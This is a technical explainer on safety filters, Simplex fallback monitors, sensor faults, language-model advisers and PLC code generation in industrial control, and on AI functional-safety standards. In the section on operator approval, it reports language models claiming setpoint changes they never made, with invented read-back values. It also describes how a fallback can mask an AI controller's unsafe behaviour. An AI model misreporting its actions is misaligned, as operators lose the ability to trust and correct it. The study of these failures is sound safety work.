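For the tank, γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 1 give a reserve of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, so the filter is the same as before. If the sensor reads 0.3 m low, this filter could let a faulty AI raise the true level to 1.7 m. An enlarged safe set doesn't prevent a spill if it includes levels above the rim, so the engineer would have to set the limit well below the rim.

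A filter that is too cautious can keep a robot from doing its task. In a simulated corridor, Nanayakkara and colleagues gave a robot false estimates that made it seem further from the walls than it was. With an ordinary filter, an error of 0.1 was enough to take the robot outside the permitted strip. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot stayed near the middle but did not follow its planned path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can even reduce the error that the system tolerates, because tiny changes in the estimate then cause sharp changes in the commands.

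### When no safe command exists

The 2025 method works wherever an ordinary barrier function does, but only if the actuator has no limits. Real valves have limits, though the tank's valve can release twice the normal inflow, which is enough for the tank filter. If the inflow more than doubled, the level would rise even with the valve fully open.

Sensor error can leave no command that is guaranteed to be safe, even with an unlimited actuator. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give the example of a state x that must stay between −1 and 1 and changes at a rate of x + u, where u is the command. Without control, the state moves away from zero. If the estimate is 0 and the error may be as large as 1, the true state could be at either end. At the upper end, u must be −1 or less, and at the lower end it must be 1 or more, so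 no command is safe for both. Under the paper's barrier condition, the conflict already arises when the error bound exceeds about 0.58.

A system can also drift into a region where no safe command exists. In a second example, with two state variables and errors of up to 0.5 in each, a filter chose a safe command whenever one existed. Runs from several starting points still ended in such a region because the filter did nothing to keep the system away from it.

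The proposed solution is to add more barrier functions, which keep the system in a smaller set of states where the direction of the command's effect is known. A safe command then exists for any bounded estimation error, but the system can operate in fewer states, and the proof again assumes that commands have no limits. The tank doesn't need the extra barrier functions because opening the valve always lowers the level.

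If no command meets the filter's safety condition, the software still has to send one. Dean and colleagues describe a common solution in which the filter allows violations of the condition but penalizes them heavily, and looks for the command that violates it least. The valve then receives a definite command, but that command isn't guaranteed to be safe. Lin and colleagues also point out that finding a suitable barrier function is difficult, so a plant needs a fallback.

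### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller, here the AI, with a simple, verified one. A monitor lets the AI run as long as the simple controller could still take over safely. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, however complex the AI is. In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still use Simplex as the layer that protects a system during operation.

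Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For a rover whose fallback only brakes, these are the states in which the braking distance, speed²/(2 × deceleration), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the AI's next command takes the rover out of this region.

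In the tank, the one-neuron controller can serve as the fallback for a more complex AI. As calculated in the section on control loops, it prevents overflow from any starting level up to 1.5 m if the sensor error is at most 0.5 m. The monitor can use the same inequality as the filter. If the AI commands 0.2 at a reading of 1.35 m, the filter raises the command to 0.5, and the level still rises by 5 cm in the next minute. The fallback instead sets the valve to 1.7, and the level falls by 7 cm.

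The AI can operate only in states from which engineers have proved that the fallback controller can recover. For complex systems, this proved region may be much smaller than the full region from which recovery is possible. Jäger and colleagues therefore use several fallback controllers for a mobile robot and calculate their safe regions for the current conditions.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. A neural network with 769 parameters controlled it under Linux, while the monitor and a simple fallback ran on the same chip in an isolated partition with its own operating system. The monitor used the pendulum's angles and speeds to calculate an index, which was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. In one test, after a strong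 push, the network drove the pendulum toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back, and then returned control to the network.

The monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time. The control cycle lasted 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds.

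However, the monitor checked only the current state, not the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. They accepted this risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. An engineer who needs a proof of safety would have to make the monitor predict the next state as well.

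A fallback can also hide an AI's faults during training. Phan and colleagues trained some networks to control a simulated pendulum by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and training the network on the replacement. They trained others by penalizing the network for its own command and ending the run safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, the networks trained with replacement issued an unrecoverable command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. Safe training runs with a fallback in place are therefore weak evidence that the AI has learned to be safe.

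### Switching back and the cost of needless switches

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. This is simple and safe, but the process loses the benefit of the AI after a single disturbance. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the state is acceptable, a faulty AI may push the process straight back to the limit, and control will alternate between the AI and the fallback.

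A gap between the two thresholds prevents this. On the pendulum, the fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the AI only when it fell below 0.1. In the tank, the monitor might wait until the reading falls to 1.1 m, which takes the fallback seven minutes from 1.4 m. Phan and colleagues suggest instead simulating the AI for some time ahead and returning control only if the simulation predicts no new switch to the fallback.

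These rules suit a bad command or a passing disturbance. A faulty sensor may give normal-looking readings while the fault is still present, so it is safer to require a person to check the sensor and reset the system.

Switching from the AI to a conventional PID controller can disturb the process. If the AI has been holding the tank at 1.1 m and the idle PID controller has a setpoint of 1.0 m, the controller's integral term keeps growing, and the valve will open much too far when the controller takes over. Engineers avoid this by continually adjusting the integral term so that the idle controller's output matches the actual valve position. Smooth transfer was one of the eight safety mechanisms in Google's data centres.

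Needless switches to conventional control lose the benefit of the AI. The cumulative-sum test on the SWaT water plant produced about eight false alarms a day. If each alarm put a plant under PID control for an hour, the AI would be off a third of the time. A needless shutdown stops production and requires a restart, which can be hazardous, as the Texas City accident showed. Frequent false trips may also tempt staff to disable the safeguard.

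Operators can also decide before startup whether to let an AI run at all. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek et al., November 2026) reports that learned controllers still rarely reach production in safety-critical processes, and attributes this to the lack of a sound way to approve them. The paper's program searches for the combinations of disturbances at which a controller begins to fail. It then uses conformal prediction to approve the controller, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, the plant stays with PID or model predictive control.

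The researchers tested the method in simulation on a paper machine with 18 sensors and on the Tennessee Eastman process. Of the controllers the program approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. The program reached a definite decision on 88.6% of all controllers.

One wrong approval in 23 is too many for a last safeguard. A controller counted as unsafe if its score fell below a threshold in more than 5% of the test scenarios, so even a correctly approved one may occasionally fail. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured result, because it only keeps the chance that a new controller is both approved and unsafe at or below 10%. The test can screen out poor controllers before they reach the plant, but the plant still needs protection while approved ones are running.

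### A sensor error that passes every check

Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.6 m too low. The controller drives the reading toward the setpoint of 1.0 m, where the true level would be 1.6 m, above the rim. The tank overflows shortly before the reading gets there, when the reading is 0.9 m and the valve command is 0.8. Both values are normal, as are the reading of 1.0 m and the command of 1.0 at the setpoint.

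None of the three layers prevents this. The command is well within any reasonable fixed limits. The filter adds its error bound of 0.1 m to the reading, predicts a level of about 1.1 m and does not intervene. The Simplex monitor uses the same inequality, so it does not switch to the fallback. Switching would not help, because the fallback receives the same false reading.

A filter with an error bound of 0.6 m would prevent this overflow. However, it would hold the level at 0.9 m instead of 1.0 m even with a perfect sensor, and it would fail to prevent an overflow if the sensor error were 0.7 m.

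One objection is that such a large error would be noticed. If the offset appeared suddenly, the reading would fall from 1.0 to 0.4 m within a minute, six times as fast as the level can actually change, and the valve would close completely for two minutes. A simple rate-of-change check would detect the drop. An operator might notice it too, and would have nine minutes to act before the tank overflowed.

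Slow drift leaves a much smaller trace than a sudden fault, which is a good reason not to rely on sudden faults as examples. If the reading drifts down by 1 mm a minute relative to the true level, the controller corrects for the drift almost as fast as it develops.

| | Sudden offset of 0.6 m | Drift of 1 mm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation of the reading from the setpoint | 60 cm | 5 mm |
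| Lowest valve command | 0 | 0.99 |
| Time until the tank overflows | 9 minutes | about 8.4 hours |
| Does the filter intervene? | No | No |

A residual test with the settings used earlier would not detect the drift either, because the residual settles at 5 mm, a tenth of the 5 cm that the cumulative-sum test allows for. Comparing inflow with outflow would require detecting a 1% difference, which is hard with ordinary flow meters. A more sensitive test would find the drift but raise more false alarms, and it would still miss a slower drift.

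The pendulum in Nesti and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, because the neural network, the monitor and the fallback all used the same two angle sensors. The isolated partition protected the monitor only from faults in the network and in Linux. Checks on the output protect against an AI that responds badly to correct readings, but not when the readings are false and the controller responds to them as it should.

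### A separate sensor for the last safeguard

The last safeguard therefore needs its own sensor. In the tank, this could be a float switch that closes the inlet when the water reaches 1.4 m, using fixed logic on separate hardware. The level rises by at most 10 cm a minute. If the switch is accurate to 2 cm, at least 8 cm remain when it trips, so the inlet valve has 48 seconds to close. The switch trips in the sixth minute with the sudden offset and after almost seven hours with the slow drift. In both cases it trips before the tank overflows, whatever level the control system displays.

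As with voting, a second sensor of the same type would be less useful, because a single cause can make both read wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a software component likewise share its design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this risk.

The safeguards at the Buncefield fuel depot in England were arranged correctly, but they failed. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, one tank had a gauge with three alarms and an independent switch that was supposed to stop the filling automatically. At 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. None of the alarms sounded, because all three depended on the gauge. The independent switch also failed, and petrol began to overflow at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded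 soon after 06:01. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

The switch had its own sensor but did not work, because staff had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the operating position. The installers thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. The gauge had also stuck intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor dealt with the problem effectively. A separate sensor is therefore not enough, and staff also need to test the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and confirm afterwards that they have left it in working order.

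Adding a second switch that can close the inlet on its own makes a missed high level less likely, but doubles the rate of false trips. Requiring both switches to trip before the inlet closes makes false trips rare, but a single failed switch can then prevent a shutdown.

The safety system also needs protection against intruders. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

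## Language models as advisers and programmers in industrial control

A large language model is a neural network that processes and generates text. Engineers are trying these models in two roles in industrial control: as advisers, which use alarms, trends and the output of diagnostic tools to recommend an action, and as programmers, which write code for a PLC. The code is easier to verify than the advice, because a finished program is fixed and engineers can analyze it before it runs. An adviser generates new text each time, so nobody can check its advice in advance.

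### Why the proofs do not carry over

To prove a limit on a small controller's output, a verifier needs a range of possible inputs. For the example tank, that range was every reading within 0.1 m of the true level. A language model's input, however, may be many pages of text. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave models a description, about 45,000 characters long, of a single plant that dries air for a test chamber.

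No simple number measures how wrong a log entry is. Adding "not" to "the bypass valve is open" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning, while rewording the whole sentence may leave the meaning intact. Sentence order matters too. When Joo and Kim shuffled the sentences of the plant description, the models' average score on nine tasks fell from 0.777 to 0.685.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Hosted models can do this even with the randomness turned off, so Kim (2026) asked every question twice in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*.

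Size is another obstacle to verifying language models. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, while Joo and Kim's models had between 9 billion and about 750 billion. Most language models are also transformers, a design that proved hard to verify even with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) points out that a language model placed directly in a fast control loop comes with no guarantee of stability or of staying within limits. Such a model may also control poorly. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) cites a test in which a model did much better at tuning a PID controller than at controlling a water tank itself.

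In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) instead let the model propose actions and have separate software check each one before it reaches the plant. If that software is a safety filter, its proof still holds, because the proof covers any command from any source. But the filter still depends on correct sensor readings. Official guidance also advises against using language models for safety decisions.

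### A language model above a diagnostic tool

Kim's October 2026 study tested whether a language model that reads a diagnostic tool's output gives better diagnoses than the tool alone. The main test used 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. Seven language models received a numerical summary of 52 process variables and chose one of the six conditions. Each answered once from the data alone, once more to measure chance variation, and once with the diagnosis from the tool, a statistical model trained on the same simulated plant.

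| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always choosing whichever of the two was right | 92.8% |

The specialist helped the language models, but a plant that already had the specialist would have lost about six percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12) by giving a language model the final decision.

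Most of the loss came from language models ignoring good advice. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the language model was right at first and the specialist was wrong, the model gave up its correct answer only 15 times. Models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 correct diagnoses from the specialist but abandoned 9 of its own 12 correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but accepted none of 15 corrections.

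Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help. They abandoned 6 correct answers instead of 15, but missed 161 corrections instead of 140. With more reasoning effort, four of the models became 5.2 points more accurate on their own but only 2.2 points more accurate with the specialist, and the 2.2-point gain could be due to chance.

The question's wording may have contributed to the result, because it described the specialist's diagnosis as not physical evidence. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough errors for the test to be informative, so the possible gain from combining the two sources may be smaller elsewhere.

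In separate tests, Kim deliberately gave the models wrong diagnoses. On data from a real semiconductor etching tool, these overturned six of 23 correct judgments, and none of the six changed when Kim repeated the question without a wrong diagnosis. On recordings of faulty bearings, the models were less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis when the data included the vibration frequencies that each fault should produce. Specific physical evidence may therefore protect against a faulty diagnostic tool, but regrouping the Tennessee Eastman data by subsystem had no clear benefit.

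A language model can also reach a wrong conclusion even when its tools are correct. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, tested six models on records from ultrasonic metal welding. One question was which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. A short conventional program could answer every question exactly, but the models' scores ranged from 39% to 100%.

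In a typical error, gpt-4.1 loaded all eight records in a row, read only the last one and named the first weld on the list. A technician would have no reason to doubt such an answer. When the researchers allowed only one tool call at a time, gpt-4.1 answered all 60 questions correctly, up from 25. How engineers connect a model to its tools can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

### Tests with a false sensor reading

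Few published experiments appear to test language models with falsified sensor readings, and Kim and Ajenifujah and colleagues did not do so. The clearest example is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulates a reactor and a distillation column in 20 fault scenarios. In five of them, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The setpoint is 3.0 bar, so a controller that brought the reading back to the setpoint would raise the true pressure to 4.2 bar. A first interlock acts at 4.0 bar, and a second stops the plant at 4.35 bar.

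The language model could change setpoints within limits, reduce the feed or start a standby pump, but it could not override the interlocks. Without the model, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with four models and different checks on their commands.

| Check on the model's commands | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
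| Format and permitted ranges only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, clearly benefited from the fixed rules, and using the same model as a judge made its result worse. In an earlier series, bad advice did more harm than no advice. While a drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

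These results are weak evidence about false readings. Vyas and Mercangöz do not give separate totals for the five scenarios with the faulty sensor, and they ran each combination only once. The interlocks used the true pressure, as if they had a perfect separate sensor, and the 30-minute simulation started from the true state of the plant. The clock also stopped while the model produced each decision, which took almost seven minutes on average in the slowest case.

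Even so, the study shows why a false reading is hard to diagnose. Its diagnostic programs sometimes confused the faulty pressure sensor with a restricted vent because the two faults had similar early symptoms.

Records of past incidents can help with such a diagnosis if the model reads them. In Joo and Kim's plant, a humidity reading that stayed at 0% had once triggered a series of shutdowns. When the models' input included this lesson, they earned full marks for identifying the trigger. When the lesson was only in a searchable journal, they earned a third of the marks, mainly because they rarely searched it.

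### Operator approval

If operators must approve each recommendation as a safeguard, they need information from a source other than the model. Joo and Kim let language models change one setpoint at a time on the real plant, with fixed software checking every command. The models brought the temperature or humidity into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. The software rejected 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because the model had chosen a setpoint it was not allowed to change. Some rejections were expected because the models had to find the permitted setpoint by trial and error.

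A bigger problem was that in at least four runs, a model reported setpoint changes it had not made. In one of these runs, the model sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. Operators should therefore check a model's recommendations and reported results against the control system's own readings and command log.

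Kim cites two papers on how people use AI advice that also give reasons for caution. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A well-written explanation could have the same effect in a control room.

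Approval also adds work when operators are already busy, since a single fault can set off several alarms at once. In one version of the OperAItor test, the model could propose new actions every five minutes while a fault lasted, which would mean up to 12 approvals an hour.

Involving the operator only when the language model and the diagnostic tool disagree could reduce the load. In Kim's main test, the operator would still have been involved in at least 38% of cases, and would not have reviewed any case in which both gave the same wrong diagnosis. None of these experiments included operators approving recommendations, so they do not show how many bad recommendations operators would approve or how much alarm load would raise that number.

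### Checking generated controller code

Engineers call one pass of a PLC through its program a scan. Suppose a language model writes these two lines to close the inlet of the example tank at 1.4 m:

inlet_open := NOT high;

high := level >= 1.4;

The code compiles, but this shows only that it follows the rules of the programming language. When the level reaches 1.4 m, the first line still uses the old value of "high", so the inlet stays open for one more scan. Swapping the lines corrects the error.

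Simulation can reveal the fault if someone checks the output at the right scan. Model checking is more thorough. The engineer writes a formal specification, such as "in every scan, if the level is at least 1.4 m, the inlet is closed". The model checker examines all possible input sequences, sometimes up to a fixed number of scans, and either proves the property or returns a counterexample. These tools work regardless of who wrote the code. PLCverif, one such tool developed at the physics laboratory CERN, has been in production use since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026).

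LLM4PLC, an early system for generating PLC code, has the language model correct errors found by a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. This raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Agents4PLC divides the work among several language-model agents that plan, write, debug and validate the code.

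In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how often control programs written by language models compile and how often they behave correctly. They ran generated programs for 301 tasks and compared every output with that of a reference program after each scan. Of 9,632 attempts by eight models, 84% compiled, but only 72% matched the reference throughout. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the last scan would have missed the faults in 98 of them.

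Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected generated programs to simulated machines that move and handle parts. When GPT-5.5 wrote the code directly, it succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The researchers also adapted four published systems to use GPT-5.5, and the table shows these systems' results on the hard cases.

| Method | Motion: task completed | Motion: safety rule broken | Handling: task completed | Handling: safety rule broken |
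|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 23% | 73% | 29% | 34% |
| LLM4PLC | 0% | 44% | 24% | 48% |
| Agents4PLC | 0% | 79% | 16% | 28% |
| AutoPLC | 13% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
| SemaPLC | 13% | 85% | 10% | 39% |

None of the four systems was consistently better than GPT-5.5 alone. The original versions might do better with more computing time, and so might newer language models. But the results show that a program can pass the checks built into such a system and still fail on the machine.

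One Agents4PLC program passed all the property checks that the system had generated for it but could not hand over a part. It waited for a sensor to confirm that the receiver had the part before letting go, but the receiver could not get the part until the program let go. The checks missed this error because the properties contained the same misunderstanding of the sensor signal. To avoid such shared errors, an engineer should write the specification separately, starting from the plant's risk analysis.

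Even a correct specification usually refers to the reported level, not the true one. A model checker can prove that the inlet closes whenever the reading reaches 1.4 m. If the sensor sticks at 0.9 m, that property still holds while the tank overflows. The engineer has to add a bound on the sensor's error and a model of the tank to make a claim about the true level, as in the earlier float-switch example.

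## Standards, official guidance and safety cases

Engineers who can prove limits on a controller, test it and back it up with a separate shutdown system still have to decide how much of each is enough. Plant operators usually look to standards, laws and official guidance for the answer. Many of these documents predate modern AI or are still drafts. Those that address AI mostly describe the work engineers should do rather than the results they have to achieve.

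### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on AI in operational technology, as NSA (2025) announced. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work, which rests on four principles:

- Understand AI. Staff should know how models fail, and keep the skills to run the plant without them.
- Consider whether AI suits the task. Operators should first check whether an established technology would do.
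- Establish governance and assurance. Someone has to be responsible for each system, and testing has to continue after installation.
- Build in oversight and failsafes. The plant should be able to bypass or replace the AI without disrupting critical operations.

The agencies recommend that engineers test first on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes, then on more realistic systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then in the live plant. ENEOS followed a similar sequence with its distillation column years before the guidance appeared.

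The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety, but they do not suggest any values. They advise limiting AI control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

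The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mainly suit office computing. The three standards documents they list as a starting point all cover AI security, not functional safety.

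The guidance is voluntary, and a company could follow a worked example in it closely and still have no figure that bears on safety. In the example, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures of a generator 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on the share of failures the AI may miss.

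### How IEC 61508 treats AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against that technique for SIL 2 and above. It does not explain how to assess a neural network that performs a safety function. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two experts at a German occupational safety institute, concludes that the standard contains "no usable information" on the subject. According to ISO/IEC (2024), mature functional safety standards generally do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

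The main obstacle to applying IEC 61508 to machine learning is the way engineers develop it. The standard assumes that they specify what the software must do, build it to that specification and trace each requirement to a test. With a trained network, data largely replaces the specification, so there may be no line of code that an assessor can match to a requirement such as "close the inlet at 1.4 m".

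A third edition of IEC 61508 was in progress in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026). Belliardi is secretary of the committee responsible for industrial automation, though he was giving his own views. He stresses that AI in manufacturing has to meet the existing safety and security standards in the meantime. One supplement already published, IEC TS 61508-3-2, covers mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software, so an engineer who has a proof of such a property can present it under that supplement.

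### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the first attempt to fill the gap. It is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. Its central idea is to classify an AI component by what it does and how well engineers can assess it. The table lists the usage levels, with an example of each for a plant like the tank.

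| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can make automatic decisions | A neural network that decides when to close the inlet in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, cannot make automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the float switch |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A language model that writes shutdown code |
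| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A language model that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller that sets the outlet valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model that forecasts energy costs on an isolated computer |

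Most AI controllers in plants with a separate safety system belong at level C. The document's example of an indirect effect is an AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Suppose a tank's float switch fails once in 100 demands. If the controller lets the water reach the switch once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a worse controller lets this happen once a month, the tank overflows about once in eight years with the same switch.

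The other scale has three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology can meet them only in part, but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Different parts of one component can fall into different classes. The program library that multiplies a network's numbers may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. The tank's one-neuron controller would probably be Class I, because an engineer can choose its two numbers by hand and explain both. Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), which adopted the report unchanged, gives no route to acceptance for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, because safety depends on the AI's separation from the safety function.

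At levels A1 to C, the example scheme also allows the model to learn only during development. A controller that keeps learning in operation, like the one in the Indiana house, would qualify only at level D.

While the report was still a draft, KAN's experts objected that an AI technology's class depends on whether it can meet the standards, not on features of the technology itself. The standards don't address AI, which is the problem the report is meant to solve. The experts also objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole plant is, so an AI controller for a water tank and one for a reactor can both be at level C. The published version kept both the classes and the usage levels, so an engineer has to take the severity of an accident from the plant's own risk analysis.

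### What TR 5469 says about testing, backups and manipulation

TR 5469 is more useful on test data. It links the data to the hazards that engineers have identified, through four questions. For the tank and a level sensor that sticks, they would be:

- Do the test data include a stuck sensor at all?
- Do they cover the ways it can happen, such as sticking high or low, while filling or draining?
- Are there enough cases, and are they varied enough?
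- Does the result stay the same when a case changes in ways that should not matter?

An engineer who answered all four questions carefully would avoid many of the weak tests described in earlier sections. But the engineer still has to work out what counts as "enough", which depends on the required risk reduction and the complexity of the operating conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards also warns that safety measures are hard to separate in a trained model. If engineers add training data on stuck sensors, the model's response to drifting sensors may change too, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

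Egawa and Mariani describe three arrangements from the draft for protection during operation. A conventional controller can take over from the AI, as in the Simplex architecture. A supervisor can restrict the AI to safe commands, as a safety filter does. If engineers know neither a safe backup nor safe limits, they can run several models and combine the outputs. The models should differ as much as possible, with separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors, though only the different sensors would help against a false level reading.

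TR 5469 covers manipulation more narrowly. It describes how small, deliberate changes to a model's inputs can greatly change its output, but leaves the control of malicious action to security standards. It also notes that the properties that make a system resilient to such attacks can conflict with those needed for functional safety. For example, software that discards unusual readings as suspicious might discard the first sign of a real overpressure. Engineers have to resolve this conflict for each plant.

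### A specification that is still a draft

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this information into requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a plant run by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

The project began as a single document. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, ISO and IEC deleted that version on 6 May 2024 and registered a new first part the same day. The project now has three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* specifies that the requirements are to be used with existing functional safety standards, so they will not replace IEC 61508.

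All three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440 were still in progress in May 2026, according to Belliardi. Comments on the draft examples had closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). At the end of June, a consultancy's webinar notice, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), still described the specification as a draft that might change. Engineers can use the drafts to see where the requirements are heading, but they cannot yet claim compliance with a finished specification.

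Belliardi lists related work that could matter as much for sensor errors. It includes ISO/IEC 25223, which covers how to quantify uncertainty in AI systems, and IEC TS 63069, which is meant to combine safety and security requirements in one framework, a task he calls "a challenge by itself". He considers security standards for plants that rely heavily on AI more urgent than safety standards, and says they are further behind. Someone who can alter sensor readings can defeat a safety function even if it meets every functional safety requirement.

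### EU law and regulators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, unlike the guidance and TR 5469. It classes AI used as a safety component as high-risk in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, but AI in a chemical plant can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that is covered by other EU laws and needs an outside assessment.

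It is not always clear which AI systems count as safety components under the Act. Its introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. An AI that sets the valves in normal operation does not fit that description well, but the legal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

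Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", for example through backup and failsafe plans. It also calls for measures against altered training data and against inputs designed to mislead a model. It therefore covers both faulty and manipulated readings, but it sets no error bound or maximum failure rate. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance, which prevents them from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. Developers still choose the thresholds themselves, and for infrastructure they normally assess their own compliance.

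The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A plant operator should therefore take the date from the Act as amended, not the 2024 text.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, and it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. In a chemical plant, the regulation would apply to a compressor, for example, but not usually to the whole chemical process.

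National regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. HSE, which regulates British chemical plants, expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety. Companies must reduce those risks, including the risk from cyber attacks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear regulators from the UK, the US and Canada took a similar approach in a 2024 joint paper, which says that the care an AI system needs depends on how autonomous it is and the consequences if it fails. Plant operators therefore still need evidence that their AI is safe, even where there are no AI standards.

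### Why compliance does not show safe behavior

A company's policy might require engineers to test the tank's controller with wrong sensor readings before using it. One team could add random errors of up to 10 cm, see the level stay close to 1.0 m and approve the controller. Another could test the same controller with constant offsets of up to 0.6 m and see the tank overflow. Both teams would have complied with the policy. To be a safety requirement, the policy must also specify the error bound, the kinds of error and the level that counts as a failure.

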